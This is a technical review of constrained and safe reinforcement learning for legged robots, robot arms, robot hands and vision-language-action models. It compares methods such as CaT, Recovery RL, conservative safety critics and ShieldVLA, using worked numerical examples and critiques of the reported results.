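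The robot, Solo-12, has a torque threshold of 3 newton-metres per joint and a force threshold of 50 newtons per foot. Suppose the largest recent excesses over these thresholds are 2 newton-metres and 100 newtons, and at one time step a joint reaches 4 newton-metres and a foot reaches 70 newtons. The torque excess is half its recent maximum, and multiplying by the torque cap of 0.25 gives 0.125. The force excess is 20% of its recent maximum, and multiplying by the force cap of 1 gives 0.2. δ is the larger value, 0.2.

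The simulation doesn't draw a random number or stop. Training instead multiplies the reward at that time step, and all later rewards, by 1 − δ:

maximise E[(1 − δ₀)r₀ + γ(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)r₁ + γ²(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)r₂ + …].

After five time steps with δ = 0.2, a factor of 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the later reward remains. The robot can therefore still learn from what happens after a violation, including how to recover from it. With PPO, the change takes only a few lines of code: multiply each reward by 1 − δ and use δ where the algorithm expects a 0 or 1 for the end of an episode. (One sentence in the paper has the reward multiplied by δ, but the printed algorithm has it right.)

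The caps determine how many steps of future reward affect learning while the robot is violating a constraint. With γ = 0.99, rewards over roughly the next 100 steps matter. If δ is 0.05 at every step, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, and the horizon shrinks to about 17 steps. At δ = 0.25, it is about four steps. Chane-Sane and colleagues raise the cap for most constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore early on and is penalized more for violations later. The cap for body collisions, knee collisions and excessive foot forces is 1 throughout.

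### Results on Solo-12

They trained each method on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs per method:

| Method | Total reward | Time with any joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ending on any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with every cap set to 1 | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The CaT paper compares CaT with N-P3O, its own reproduction of P3O with changes from earlier work on legged robots. P3O penalises only the cost above a limit. CaT earned 15% more reward than N-P3O and exceeded the torque limit one sixteenth as often.

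The comparison has weaknesses. Chane-Sane and colleagues built all the baselines themselves. They had to turn two of the walking-style constraints into rewards for N-P3O because it learned poorly otherwise, and their early-termination baseline lacked the recurrent network that Sun and colleagues considered important. The table covers only torque, one of several kinds of constraint. Still, the two zeros are strong evidence that graded termination matters when there are more than 60 constraints.

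They then ran CaT on the real robot, with 40 attempts per obstacle spread over four trained policies. An external motion-capture system tracked the robot so that the software could supply the height of the ground around it. The table gives the success rate, followed by the share of time with any joint above the torque limit:

| Obstacle | CaT, task as reward | CaT, task as constraint | CaT, style limits always on |
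|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, from the front | 100%, 0.08% | 97.5%, 0.5% | 50%, 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5%, 0.3% | 85%, 1.8% | 40%, 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5%, 0.3% | 95%, 1.2% | 30%, 2.0% |
| High platform | 77.5%, 1.1% | 85%, 3.4% | 17.5%, 5.4% |

In the version with the task as a constraint, the robot loses future reward when it strays too far from the commanded speed, including when it stands still in front of an obstacle. It stood still in front of the sideways stairs less often in this version, but exceeded the torque limit about three times as much on average. The last column shows how much worse the robot does if the posture and gait limits stay on over rough ground.

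The real-robot test included no other constrained algorithm, so it shows that CaT's policies transfer to hardware but not that they transfer better than those trained with other constrained algorithms.

### What later users found

Several robotics groups have since adopted CaT, mostly for its simplicity. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it instead of hard-to-tune reward penalties to limit quantities such as the force between the feet and the ground. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines it with PPO and notes that the formulation covers only special cases of constrained reinforcement learning, but that these are enough for most robot control.

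*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* describes a practical way to choose the thresholds from the recorded joint movements of an ordinary walking policy. The researchers set the leg thresholds near the recorded range so the robot could still react quickly. They set the arm thresholds towards the low end of the range because most of the larger arm movements were oscillation. The joint speed threshold is 10 radians per second for the lower body and 1.5 for the upper body.

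*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which concerns catching tumbling objects in space, counts taking the maximum as an advantage. Simultaneous violations don't add up to an overwhelming signal, so a designer can add constraints without retuning the others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that several violations at once are penalized no more than the worst of them alone. In the Solo-12 example, the foot force already gives δ = 0.2, so the torque excess could rise from 50% to 80% of its recent maximum without raising δ.

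*SCoCaT* (2026) tested plain CaT on spacecraft docking. The spacecraft satisfied every safety constraint but almost never completed the task, because it stopped outside the corridor leading to the goal. It probably stopped there because entering the corridor risked violations, which would have cut the reward for docking before the learner had ever experienced it. *SCoCaT* proposes making some constraints depend on success and adding a second critic that ignores CaT's terminations, so that critic can still learn that states in the corridor are valuable.

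### A price without a limit

Chane-Sane and colleagues begin with a limit on the share of time a policy spends in violation, but in their final objective they replace it with a penalty for violations, equal to δ times the reward the robot could still earn. If that reward is 50 points, the penalty for a time step with δ = 0.2 is 10 points.

Doubling all the rewards also doubles the future reward lost to a violation, so the best policy stays the same, as in a CMDP but not with a fixed penalty. The loss starts small, because an untrained robot has little future reward to lose, and grows as the robot improves. There is also no multiplier to overshoot. If random jolts make a limit impossible to meet, a multiplier would keep growing, but δ can't exceed its cap.

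The drawback is that a designer cannot set a target unsafe rate, such as 2%, and expect the policy to match it. The rate depends on the caps, the rewards and the difficulty of the task, and the designer learns it only by measuring the trained policy. If the rate is 4%, the designer has to change a cap and train again, much as they would with a penalty weight. A rate of 0.1% meets the target, but the robot may be slower than it needs to be, because CaT discourages every violation, even when the designer would tolerate more.

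Adding a constant to the rewards also changes how cautious the robot is. With γ = 0.99, one extra point per time step adds up to 100 points of future reward, so a violation with δ = 0.2 loses up to 20 more points. In ordinary reinforcement learning with continuing episodes, the same constant would not change the best policy. The unsafe rate is therefore worth checking again after adding a constant to make the rewards positive.

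### Replacing a risky command

All of these methods let the robot fail during training and learn from its failures. On real hardware, it is better to stop a dangerous command before the robot carries it out. That requires a *safety critic*, a network that predicts how likely a command is to lead to failure.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train such a critic with the target

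Q(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ Uₜ + (1 − Uₜ) γ_risk Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁).

As with RESPO's failure probability φ, the target is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise the predicted risk at the next step multiplied by a discount factor γ_risk. Unlike φ, the critic's estimate depends on the command as well as the state. The target includes the factor 1 − Uₜ because episodes end at the first failure.

The robot has a task policy, trained only to earn reward, and a recovery policy, trained to reduce the predicted risk. It carries out the task policy's proposed command if the predicted risk is at most a threshold ε_risk. Otherwise it carries out a command from the recovery policy.

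The threshold and the discount factor determine how early the recovery policy takes over. With γ_risk = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.2, a failure that is certain to happen in 15 steps has a predicted risk of 0.21 and triggers the recovery policy, but one 16 steps ahead does not. At 15 commands per second, this gives the robot one second to escape, which may be too little for a fast arm with a heavy load.

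The task policy has to learn from steps at which the recovery policy overrode its action. Thananjeyan and colleagues record these steps as if the robot had carried out the task policy's proposed action. If the task policy proposes driving into an obstacle and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the task policy learns that its proposed action moves the robot backwards. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

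As a side effect, the task policy may keep outputting dangerous commands because the recovery policy always prevents the damage. The critic and the recovery policy therefore have to stay on the deployed robot, whereas a policy trained with a multiplier can run alone.

The critic also needs examples of failure before the robot starts learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these deliberately, for instance by steering towards the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task in which an arm must pull out one block without toppling the others, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps, but much worse with fewer. Omitting this preparation hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy once task training began.

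In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations over all of training was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the best of five earlier methods. On a real surgical research robot, which had to come within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was about three times higher, based on three training runs per method.

The ratio of successes to violations can be misleading by itself. The Recovery RL paper adds 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so 99 successes with nine violations give a ratio of 10, and so do nine successes with no violations. The paper also reports a more meaningful result, which is that Recovery RL usually had fewer violations than the other methods and a similar number of successes.

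### Choosing the least risky command

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't require training a separate recovery policy. When the critic predicts that a command is too risky, the robot draws another from the same policy, up to 100 times. If none is acceptable, it uses the one with the lowest predicted risk.

When a robot picks the command with the lowest predicted failure probability out of many, that prediction is likely to be too low. Suppose 100 candidate commands all have a true failure probability of 10%, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest prediction will typically be about 2.5%, so a command that is no safer than the rest appears to have a quarter of its true risk. This error grows with the number of candidates the robot compares.

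Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter it by training the critic to overestimate risk. An extra term in the training objective raises the predicted risk of commands the current policy would choose and lowers it for commands in the recorded data. Commands unlike any the robot has tried therefore have a high predicted risk until the robot has evidence about them.

Their threshold depends on recent experience:

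ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F),

where χ is the permitted failure probability per episode and F the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If F rises above 0.03, the threshold becomes negative, and since no probability is below zero, the robot falls back on the least risky candidate. In practice, they draw all 100 candidates and take the one with the lowest predicted risk whether or not any meets the threshold. Read literally, the threshold then makes no difference to the choice. The permitted failure probability still matters, because they also train the policy with a multiplier.

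In five simulated tasks, the method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, at similar or better task performance. In one task, a four-legged robot learned to walk, starting from a controller that could already stand.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the failure probability after every update. One term of the bound is divided by (1 − γ)², which at γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000, so the bound is uninformative unless each update barely changes the policy. In their experiments, the robots failed quite a few times even with χ = 0, because the critic was still inaccurate early in training. After about 500 episodes, average failures had dropped below the permitted level.

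### Learning from failures elsewhere

The critic can detect danger only after training on enough failures, but the designer wants to avoid collecting them. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead uses records of failures from similar robots. Its example is a robot that has lost power in one joint, which changes the movements that lead to a fall but not what counts as one.

MESA trains the safety critic on recordings from several versions of the robot. It uses *meta-learning*, which searches for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new version. MESA then adapts the critic to a small recording from that version and continues training as in Recovery RL, with the same target and threshold rule.

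In five simulated tasks, MESA cut violations by up to half while keeping task performance similar. The advantage was clearest for running robots with a disabled joint. In simple navigation tasks, where the safe region hardly changed between versions, training one critic on the pooled data did nearly as well.

For a simulated runner with a disabled joint, the new recording contained 40,000 time steps. Using only 10,000 of them was enough, but with 5,000 or 2,500 the critic became inaccurate and performance fell. Even those 10,000 steps came from random movements that continued after each violation. On a real robot, many of those violations would be damaging falls, so the method reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for dangerous data.

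The critic starts out too pessimistic, which Luo and colleagues consider helpful because it prevents violations until the critic has adapted to the new task. They attribute the pessimism to recordings that consist largely of violations. But by their own counts, violations make up about 4% to 28% of the recorded steps, so the pessimism may come more from how often the recorded policies went on to fail.

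### When the critic is wrong

A critic that underestimates risk allows failures, and one that overestimates it hinders the task. Because most commands are safe, even a fairly accurate critic mostly interferes with safe ones. Suppose 1% of the peg robot's commands are dangerous, and the critic flags 95% of those but also 5% of the safe ones. In an episode of 150 steps, it flags about nine commands, of which only one or two are dangerous. It still misses a dangerous command about once every 13 episodes.

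Training also corrects the critic more easily when it wrongly allows a command than when it wrongly forbids one. The robot tries the allowed command and fails, which gives the critic a new example. It doesn't try the forbidden command, so it collects no evidence that the command was safe.

Predicting danger accurately doesn't prevent a violation if the robot can't get back to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation the recovery policy couldn't handle. They suggest also using the critic's warning to call a human. In block-pulling tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the robot did much better than one trained directly on the critic's output, possibly because planning made it less sensitive to the critic's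 errors.

### Over-cautious policies

A policy can become too cautious even when nothing vetoes its actions. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, using a small grid that represents an island. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode with a penalty. After early failures, its reward estimates became low everywhere, even far from the water, and it then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When it also received the distance to the nearest water, it learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and reached the goal.

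Real tasks don't come with such a distance, so the SRPL method learns one. After each episode, it labels every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe one. A network learns to predict the distribution of this number, up to a fixed horizon. It trains on experience from many earlier policies, so its predictions depend less on the current policy's behavior. SRPL gives the prediction to the policy as an extra input and doesn't block any of the policy's commands.

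Mani and colleagues added this input to several existing algorithms. One task was turning a pen with a simulated 24-joint hand, where dropping the pen counts as a failure. Adding the input to constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older CMDP algorithm, raised average return on this task from 4,154 to 7,176 and reduced failures during training from 6,667 to 4,797. In simulated driving, CPO's success rate rose from 9% to 47% and its total cost fell by about a quarter. Results varied a lot between the five training runs, but all four algorithms in this comparison improved in safety and task performance on both tasks.

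They also tested the conservative critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues on Safety Gym tasks. The critics kept violations low but earned less reward than another method that had no veto. Adding the new input improved the critics' task performance.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that counting steps can miss a danger that is distant but unavoidable. At the start of a long one-way track that ends in a crash, the nearest unsafe state is many steps away, so the robot looks safe even though it can no longer avoid the crash. The count also ignores severity, so a dropped pen and a broken finger get the same count if both are five steps away.

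## Results on robot arms and hands

Zhang and colleagues surveyed contact tasks and found that most learned policies choose only target positions, forces or stiffnesses for a low-level controller, which drives the motors. Either the policy or the controller can be responsible for a low contact force, so to show which one was, a study has to vary one and keep the other fixed.

### Ending the episode at a force limit

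In 2020, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained an industrial arm in episodes that end at any collision, defined as a contact force above the limit. Before weighting, their reward includes a penalty of 10 for a safety violation and a bonus of 200 for finishing the task. The same penalty applies to every kind of violation, so it works like a union of the unsafe conditions. The method sets no limit on expected cost.

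To find out whether the penalty helps, they trained eight versions of the policy with and without it. In simulation, the arm had to insert a cube-shaped peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. The versions differ in the controller below the policy and in how many of its settings the policy can change. A *parallel* controller follows a position target and a force target together, while an *admittance* controller makes the hand respond to a push like a mass on a damped spring. The table gives the average number of collisions per training session of 50,000 time steps (about 42 minutes of robot time) for four of the versions:

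| Controller | Numbers the policy sets | Without penalty | With penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 14 | 206 | 121 | 41% |
| Parallel | 19 | 392 | 183 | 53% |
| Admittance | 13 | 462 | 300 | 35% |
| Admittance | 18 | 457 | 451 | 1% |

(The paper divides by the smaller count, so it gives the second reduction as 115%.)

The controller is the same within each row, so the reduction comes from what the policy learned. But the choice of controller matters at least as much. With the penalty, the better admittance version had more than twice as many collisions as the better parallel one.

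On the real arm, the admittance version had fewer collisions than the parallel version, reversing the order seen in simulation. In the ring task, the parallel version averaged 45 collisions per session and the admittance version 34. In a second task, pushing a metal peg into a pulley with only 0.05 millimetres of clearance, the counts were 26 and 4. The pulley's centre was slightly flexible, which made contact gentler. Each version had only two training sessions per task, so some of the difference may be luck, but the simulated ranking was clearly a poor predictor of the real one.

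After first touching the pulley, the trained admittance policy slowed down and softened the arm. Once the peg was aligned, it stiffened the arm again to push the peg in. In the attempt the paper plots, it finished after about 130 time steps, whereas the untrained policy failed after 200.

All the collision counts come from training, when the policy was still exploring. They show how much damage learning might do, but not how often a finished policy would exceed the force limit.

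### A controller that gives way

Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, trained an arm to wipe ink off a whiteboard. The policy uses a camera image to choose the hand's target and stiffness at 60 Hz, and a lower-level controller runs at 1,000 Hz. In simulation, the episode ends with a large penalty if the arm hits the table. Early in training, the robot also gets a small reward for touching the board with less than 40 N. Training uses this penalty and reward, with no limit on an expected cost.

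The controller handles collisions that did not occur in the policy's training. It compares the arm's momentum with what the motor torques should have produced, and attributes the difference to an outside push. If the estimated torque from that push exceeds 1.5 newton-metres at any joint, the controller treats it as a contact. This gives a real robot an indicator of unwanted body contact without touch sensors all over the arm, though its sensitivity depends on where the contact is. A push 50 centimetres from a joint's axis reaches the threshold at 3 N, but a push within 10 centimetres of every joint's axis needs at least 15 N.

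The arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to place its hand, so the elbow can move while the hand stays where it is. The controller normally uses this freedom to hold a preferred posture. After it detects a contact, it stops pushing the elbow towards the obstacle, and the arm gives way while the hand keeps wiping.

In the main test, a block of black foam on the whiteboard triggered an error in the policy, which moved the arm sideways into a plastic bottle. An ordinary compliant controller pressed on the bottle with nearly three times as much force as the new one. The estimated torque reached 10 newton-metres with the ordinary controller and stayed below 5 with the new one. These reductions came from the new controller, since the learned policy caused the collision. When people pushed the arm during wiping, the hand moved up to 4 centimetres off course with the ordinary controller and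 less than 1 with the new one.

The force at the hand peaked at about 5 N, and the two controllers performed similarly. Zhu and colleagues call forces above 40 N unsafe, but they also say the arm can apply at most 40 N, so staying below that threshold is a weak test. They tested only one task and report no success rates. Their results show that a good controller can make a policy's mistakes less harmful, but they don't show how often the policy makes mistakes.

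### Limiting power instead of force

In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025) limit mechanical power, which is force multiplied by speed in the direction of the force. For example, if the limit is 2 watts, the controller halves a command that would push with 10 newtons at 0.4 metres per second, because that would take 4 watts. During training, exceeding the limit also incurs a penalty and may end the episode.

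A second rule limits total energy. The robot starts with a full *energy tank*, a number that falls by the energy of each movement. When it reaches zero, the controller scales every command down to zero. In the published formula, the tank never refills, so it works like the remaining budget in the method of Sootla and colleagues, except that it is measured in joules and the controller enforces it directly.

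A power limit cannot replace a force limit, because a robot that presses on a wall with 50 N without moving uses no mechanical power, even if someone's hand is between the robot and the wall. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining energy-based control with explicit bounds on force, which would cover this case.

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of policy on a real arm, with the same tank and power limit. One kind chooses a new velocity at every time step. The other chooses the weights of a few smooth curves that together describe a whole movement. The arm had to slide a plastic cylinder through a winding maze about a metre long, guided only by touch and its own joint readings, after training in straight corridors:

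| Measure | Whole movements | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 89% | 60% |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Force exceeded 5% of the time | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Progress within the time limit | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The smoother movements probably explain the difference between the two policies, since both had the energy tank. The step-by-step policy got slightly further on average within the time limit but finished less often. Huang and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made. With ten attempts per policy, nine successes against six could easily be chance, but the same success rates over a hundred attempts each would be convincing.

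They also write that the tank reliably enforces the power limit, although measured power exceeded it 2.3% of the time even with the better policy. This is probably because the controller scales the *commanded* force, while the sensor also measures forces from impacts and friction. For a CMDP, 2.3% is the unsafe rate that remains with the low-level controller running, so a limit of D = 2% on that rate would still require changing the policy.

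The simulated box-pushing experiments compared step-by-step and whole-movement policies, each trained with and without the tank. The step-by-step policy without the tank was the least stable of the four, and the whole-movement policy with the tank had the lowest peaks in power.

### Robot hands at the piano

OmniPiano, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, trains simulated hands with standard CMDP algorithms and real cost limits. Its four kinds of safety cost cover finger joints outside a permitted range, excessive total motor power, contact forces between hands, and overuse of an "injured" thumb. Every safe-learning task in the reported experiments limits only one cost, either joint range or power, so the results don't show how well the benchmark's weighted sum of costs works.

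The thresholds are arbitrary, and Xu and colleagues describe them as benchmark parameters. For example, one joint in each finger may use only the middle half of its natural range. In the two-handed version of *Für Elise*, the cost at each time step is the share of ten such joints outside that range. The limit is 19.95 over 399 steps, or 5% on average. This average, like those over a legged robot's joints, would allow one joint to be out of range half the time if the other nine never were.

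The experiments compared four constrained algorithms with an unconstrained PPO on six tasks, with three training runs of five million time steps each. The constrained algorithms were PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, a version of CRPO, and CUP, which updates the policy cautiously. All four reduced the safety cost, but their effect on the music depended on the constraint. With joint-range limits, CPO and CRPO played as well as the unconstrained policy. With power limits, the constrained policies pressed the right keys less accurately.

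This difference makes sense because a finger can often reach the same key with its joints in another position. Once training finds that position, a joint-range limit may barely restrict the policy. Pressing many keys quickly, however, takes some power with any fingering.

Tests with more hands are harder to interpret. On one piece, policies with four hands earned less reward than those with two and had more trouble keeping their cost down. But the total power allowance was the same in both cases, so each hand had half as much power when there were four. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of joints the policy controls.

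They also varied the limit on a four-handed power task from 4.32 to 144. With CPO, the two stricter limits gave less reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones. With CUP, the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing at the end of training. Loosening a limit can't reduce the best achievable reward, because every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. CUP's result therefore probably reflects training more than the task, although accuracy isn't the same as reward. Both algorithms also finished with average costs above the strictest limit.

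The robot hands had not yet learned to play the pieces well. In the benchmark's ordinary tests, without safety limits, key accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.42 for *Für Elise* and 0.63 for *Clair de lune*. A constraint that doesn't reduce an unskilled policy's performance might still greatly reduce that of a skilled one.

### Vision-language-action models with cost limits

A vision-language-action model can attempt many tasks, so nobody can write a separate set of sensor thresholds for each one. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines safety requirements, deliberately elicits many kinds of unsafe behaviour and then constrains the model. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA uses a CMDP with a separate limit for each safety cost. Its unsafe situations involve corners, blind spots, dangerous equipment and fragile objects, along with a category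 called "critical". The training algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian.

According to a second-hand summary, Failure First's *SafeVLA*, SafeVLA reduced the cost of safety violations on mobile manipulation tasks by 83.58% while maintaining task performance. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) trained SafeVLA themselves as a baseline for their own method and got a more mixed result. Compared with training that ignored safety, SafeVLA reduced the cost by 86% when a simulated household robot only had to drive to a target, but by 36% when the robot also had to handle an object.

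One objection to SafeVLA is that nothing enforces its limits after training. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such a robot's safety still depends on a model's probabilistic output, and proposes an explicit constraint layer that corrects commands at run time without further training. A learned policy and a compliant controller split the work in the same way. However, the layer needs information about where the obstacles are and which contacts are allowed, and it can't enforce a constraint that nobody has specified.

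The pruning study showed that an episode can be both successful and unsafe, and the benchmark *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is devoted to this difference between success and safety. Tayal and Nambi count an episode as successful only if the robot reaches its goal *without any violation*. By this measure, SafeVLA raised success on the object-handling task from 15% to 34%. Some or all of that gain may come from episodes in which the robot would have reached its goal anyway but now does so safely.

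### A worst-case margin instead of a sum

ShieldVLA replaces the expected sum of costs with the worst margin still to come, an idea from reachability theory. Its critic learns from the target

Q(o, a) ≈ (1 − γ) m(o) + γ max(m(o), Q(o′, a′)),

where o is the robot's observation, m(o) its margin, and o′ and a′ the next observation and action. (Tayal and Nambi give safe states positive margins. The signs here are reversed, so that positive still means unsafe.) Suppose the present margin is −0.4, which is safe, but the critic predicts a worst margin of 0.3 from the next state. With γ = 0.99, the target is −0.004 + 0.297 = 0.293, so the action counts as unsafe before anything has gone wrong.

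Training then updates the policy using only the reward, except in states where the critic predicts a violation. There it ignores the reward and moves the action in the direction that lowers Q. This safety update gets stronger when the average cost exceeds a budget, much like a multiplier, but it has no effect in states the critic predicts are safe. After training, the policy runs without the critic.

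In theory, a positive Q means that no later action can prevent a violation. But for robots with continuous actions, the next action in the target comes from the current policy, not the safest possible one, so a positive Q may mean only that the current policy would fail.

Two of the five test environments involve an arm. In one, the household robot fetches an object. In the other, a simulated Franka arm has to reach a target on a table without hitting an upright cylinder. Each result comes from 200 test episodes:

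| Method | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost | Reach: success | Reach: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 15% | 14.1 | 10% | 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 34% | 8.98 | 34% | 13.4 |
| VisionCBF, a safety filter | 18% | 6.34 | 29% | 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA | 49% | 5.50 | 45% | 3.50 |
| ShieldVLA with a binary collision signal | 60% | 7.14 | 25% | 1.20 |

ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and lower cost than SafeVLA on both tasks. Repeating its training three times gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 3 or 4 percentage points in success rate. Tayal and Nambi report that it reduced cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA over all five environments, but the reductions in their results table average about 47%. Even on the reaching task, which has a single obstacle, the policy failed or behaved unsafely in more than half of the episodes.

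These tests don't show that the worst-case margin works for contact tasks. Avoiding a cylinder isn't contact-rich under the 2025 survey's definition, because the arm can do it without touching anything. The peg task requires the robot to press against the hole, and a critic that wrongly predicts a violation there would also remove the reward signal for inserting the peg.

Tayal and Nambi also tested the switch between reward and safety by replacing it with an ordinary penalty based on the same critic. Success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80, but they ran this comparison only on a wheeled robot.

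### Graded signals and early warnings

ShieldVLA normally uses a graded margin. The last row of the table shows its results with a binary margin, which is −1 when the robot is safe and +5 during a collision. On the reaching task, the binary version had about a third of the graded version's cost but much less success. On the fetching task, it had more success but a higher cost. A designer with a cost limit of 2 on the reaching task would have to choose the binary version, since the graded one exceeds that limit.

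Tayal and Nambi explain the low success on the reaching task by saying that a binary signal makes training switch to safety too early. The target formula supports this. If a collision lies k steps ahead and every state before it has a margin of −1, the critic's value is

Q = 6γᵏ − 1.

With γ = 0.99, Q is positive up to 178 steps before the collision, so a policy heading for the cylinder gets no reward signal over that long stretch. If the earlier states had a margin of −3 because the arm was far from the cylinder, Q would be 8γᵏ − 3 and would turn positive only 97 steps before the collision.

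The published formula keeps only (1 − γ)m for the last state of an episode, although the accompanying text says that a final state should keep its whole margin. With the formula as published, a collision that ends the episode has a value of 0.05 instead of 5, and the warning with the binary signal shrinks from 178 steps to four. Any reimplementation should therefore keep the whole margin for the final state.

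The ShieldVLA paper also tests both methods in scenes with changed colours and lighting. On the fetching task, ShieldVLA's cost rose from 5.50 to 7.18 and SafeVLA's from 8.98 to 12.66. The paper attributes ShieldVLA's smaller increase to the critic becoming more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and steering the policy towards recovery sooner. That can't be the direct cause, because the critic doesn't act after training. The policy must have learned something that carries over, such as staying farther from obstacles, but the test doesn't show what.

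### Letting a vision-language model score safety

The graded margin doesn't come from a sensor. During training, a *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images, looks at every camera frame and gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of several questions. The software multiplies the scores by weights chosen by hand and adds them up. For two of the navigation environments there are five questions. Two invented frames show how the sum behaves:

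| Question | Weight | Touching a box while backing away | Squeezing past a box without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Is the robot moving towards it? | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the robot touching it? | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| How hidden is it from view? | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| How little room is there to move? | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 10 | 12.5 |

The frame without contact gets the higher score, so no threshold on this sum can count the frame with contact as unsafe and the other as safe. That may be useful during training, when a near miss is a valuable warning, but it is a problem if the designer wants to count collisions. A union that included a separate contact indicator would count the frame with contact as unsafe whatever the other scores were. The reaching task uses only two criteria, the arm's distance from the cylinder and whether they overlap.

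The software then converts the weighted sum into a margin. Each episode has one label, safe or unsafe, which the software assigns to every frame in the episode. If the arm hits the cylinder only in the last ten frames of 150, the 140 earlier frames are labeled unsafe too. The software fits a curve that predicts this label from the weighted sum, so the curve estimates how likely a frame is to come from an unsafe episode. The margin is zero where a frame is equally likely to come from a safe or an unsafe episode, which is a different boundary from the one between missing the cylinder and touching it.

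This approach needs far fewer labels than judging every frame by hand, and it can cover hazards with no simple sensor rule, such as a vase too close to the edge of a shelf. A larger model finds missing questions by comparing pairs of frames that the scores rank in the wrong order and proposing a question that would have separated them. Most serious failures are likely to be in rare frames, and Tayal and Nambi found that scoring models with fewer than eight billion parameters scored these frames unreliably even with the extra questions.

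*SafeDojo* (2026) relies even more on learned predictions. It trains a vision-language-action model inside a *world model*, a network that predicts video of what would happen after the robot's actions. SafeDojo estimates task progress from the predicted frames and collision risk from the world model's internal representation, then trains the policy in CMDP style. This training doesn't require breaking any real or simulated objects. But, as with safety critics, the policy will tend to find actions whose danger the world model underestimates.

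### Failures that a learned cost misses

A constraint applies only to the failures that its unsafe-state function detects. Let ρ be the true unsafe rate, s the share of unsafe time steps that a learned U detects and f the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags. The measured unsafe rate is then

sρ + f(1 − ρ).

If U detects 80% of unsafe steps and never flags a safe one, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%. A designer might conclude that lowering the limit to 1.6% solves the problem. It doesn't, because training changes which failures occur. Suppose a camera sees every collision of the hand but none of the elbow, the two never happen together, and the limit is 2%:

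| Policy | Hand collisions | Elbow collisions | True unsafe rate | Measured unsafe rate | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 80% |
| After training, elbow unchanged | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| After training, elbow takes a shortcut | 2% | 6% | 8% | 2% | 25% |

In the last row, the policy meets its limit even though the robot is unsafe four times as often as the limit permits. Elbow collisions add nothing to the measured cost, so the policy learns to allow them whenever they save time. Even a limit of zero would not prevent these collisions. The 80% measured before training is weak evidence of how well the detector works on the trained policy, so the detector has to be tested again on the policy that will run.

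False alarms have the opposite effect and force the robot to be more cautious than the designer intended. If U wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, those flags use up about half of a 2% limit. This problem is easier to notice than missed failures, because an over-cautious robot does its job badly, while a missed failure keeps the measured rate of unsafe steps low.

Force is a particular problem for camera-based costs. A peg pressed against a rim with 8 N looks almost the same as one pressed with 12 N, but only the second exceeds a 10 N limit. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that models trained on images and language still get limits on force and tolerance wrong, and that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce. Where a force sensor exists, it should provide the force indicator, and the learned function can cover hazards the sensor can't detect. The union of the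 two flags a state as unsafe if either does, so it misses a failure only if both miss it. If each missed 20% of some kind of collision and their errors were independent, the union would miss 4%, but it would also raise both sets of false alarms.

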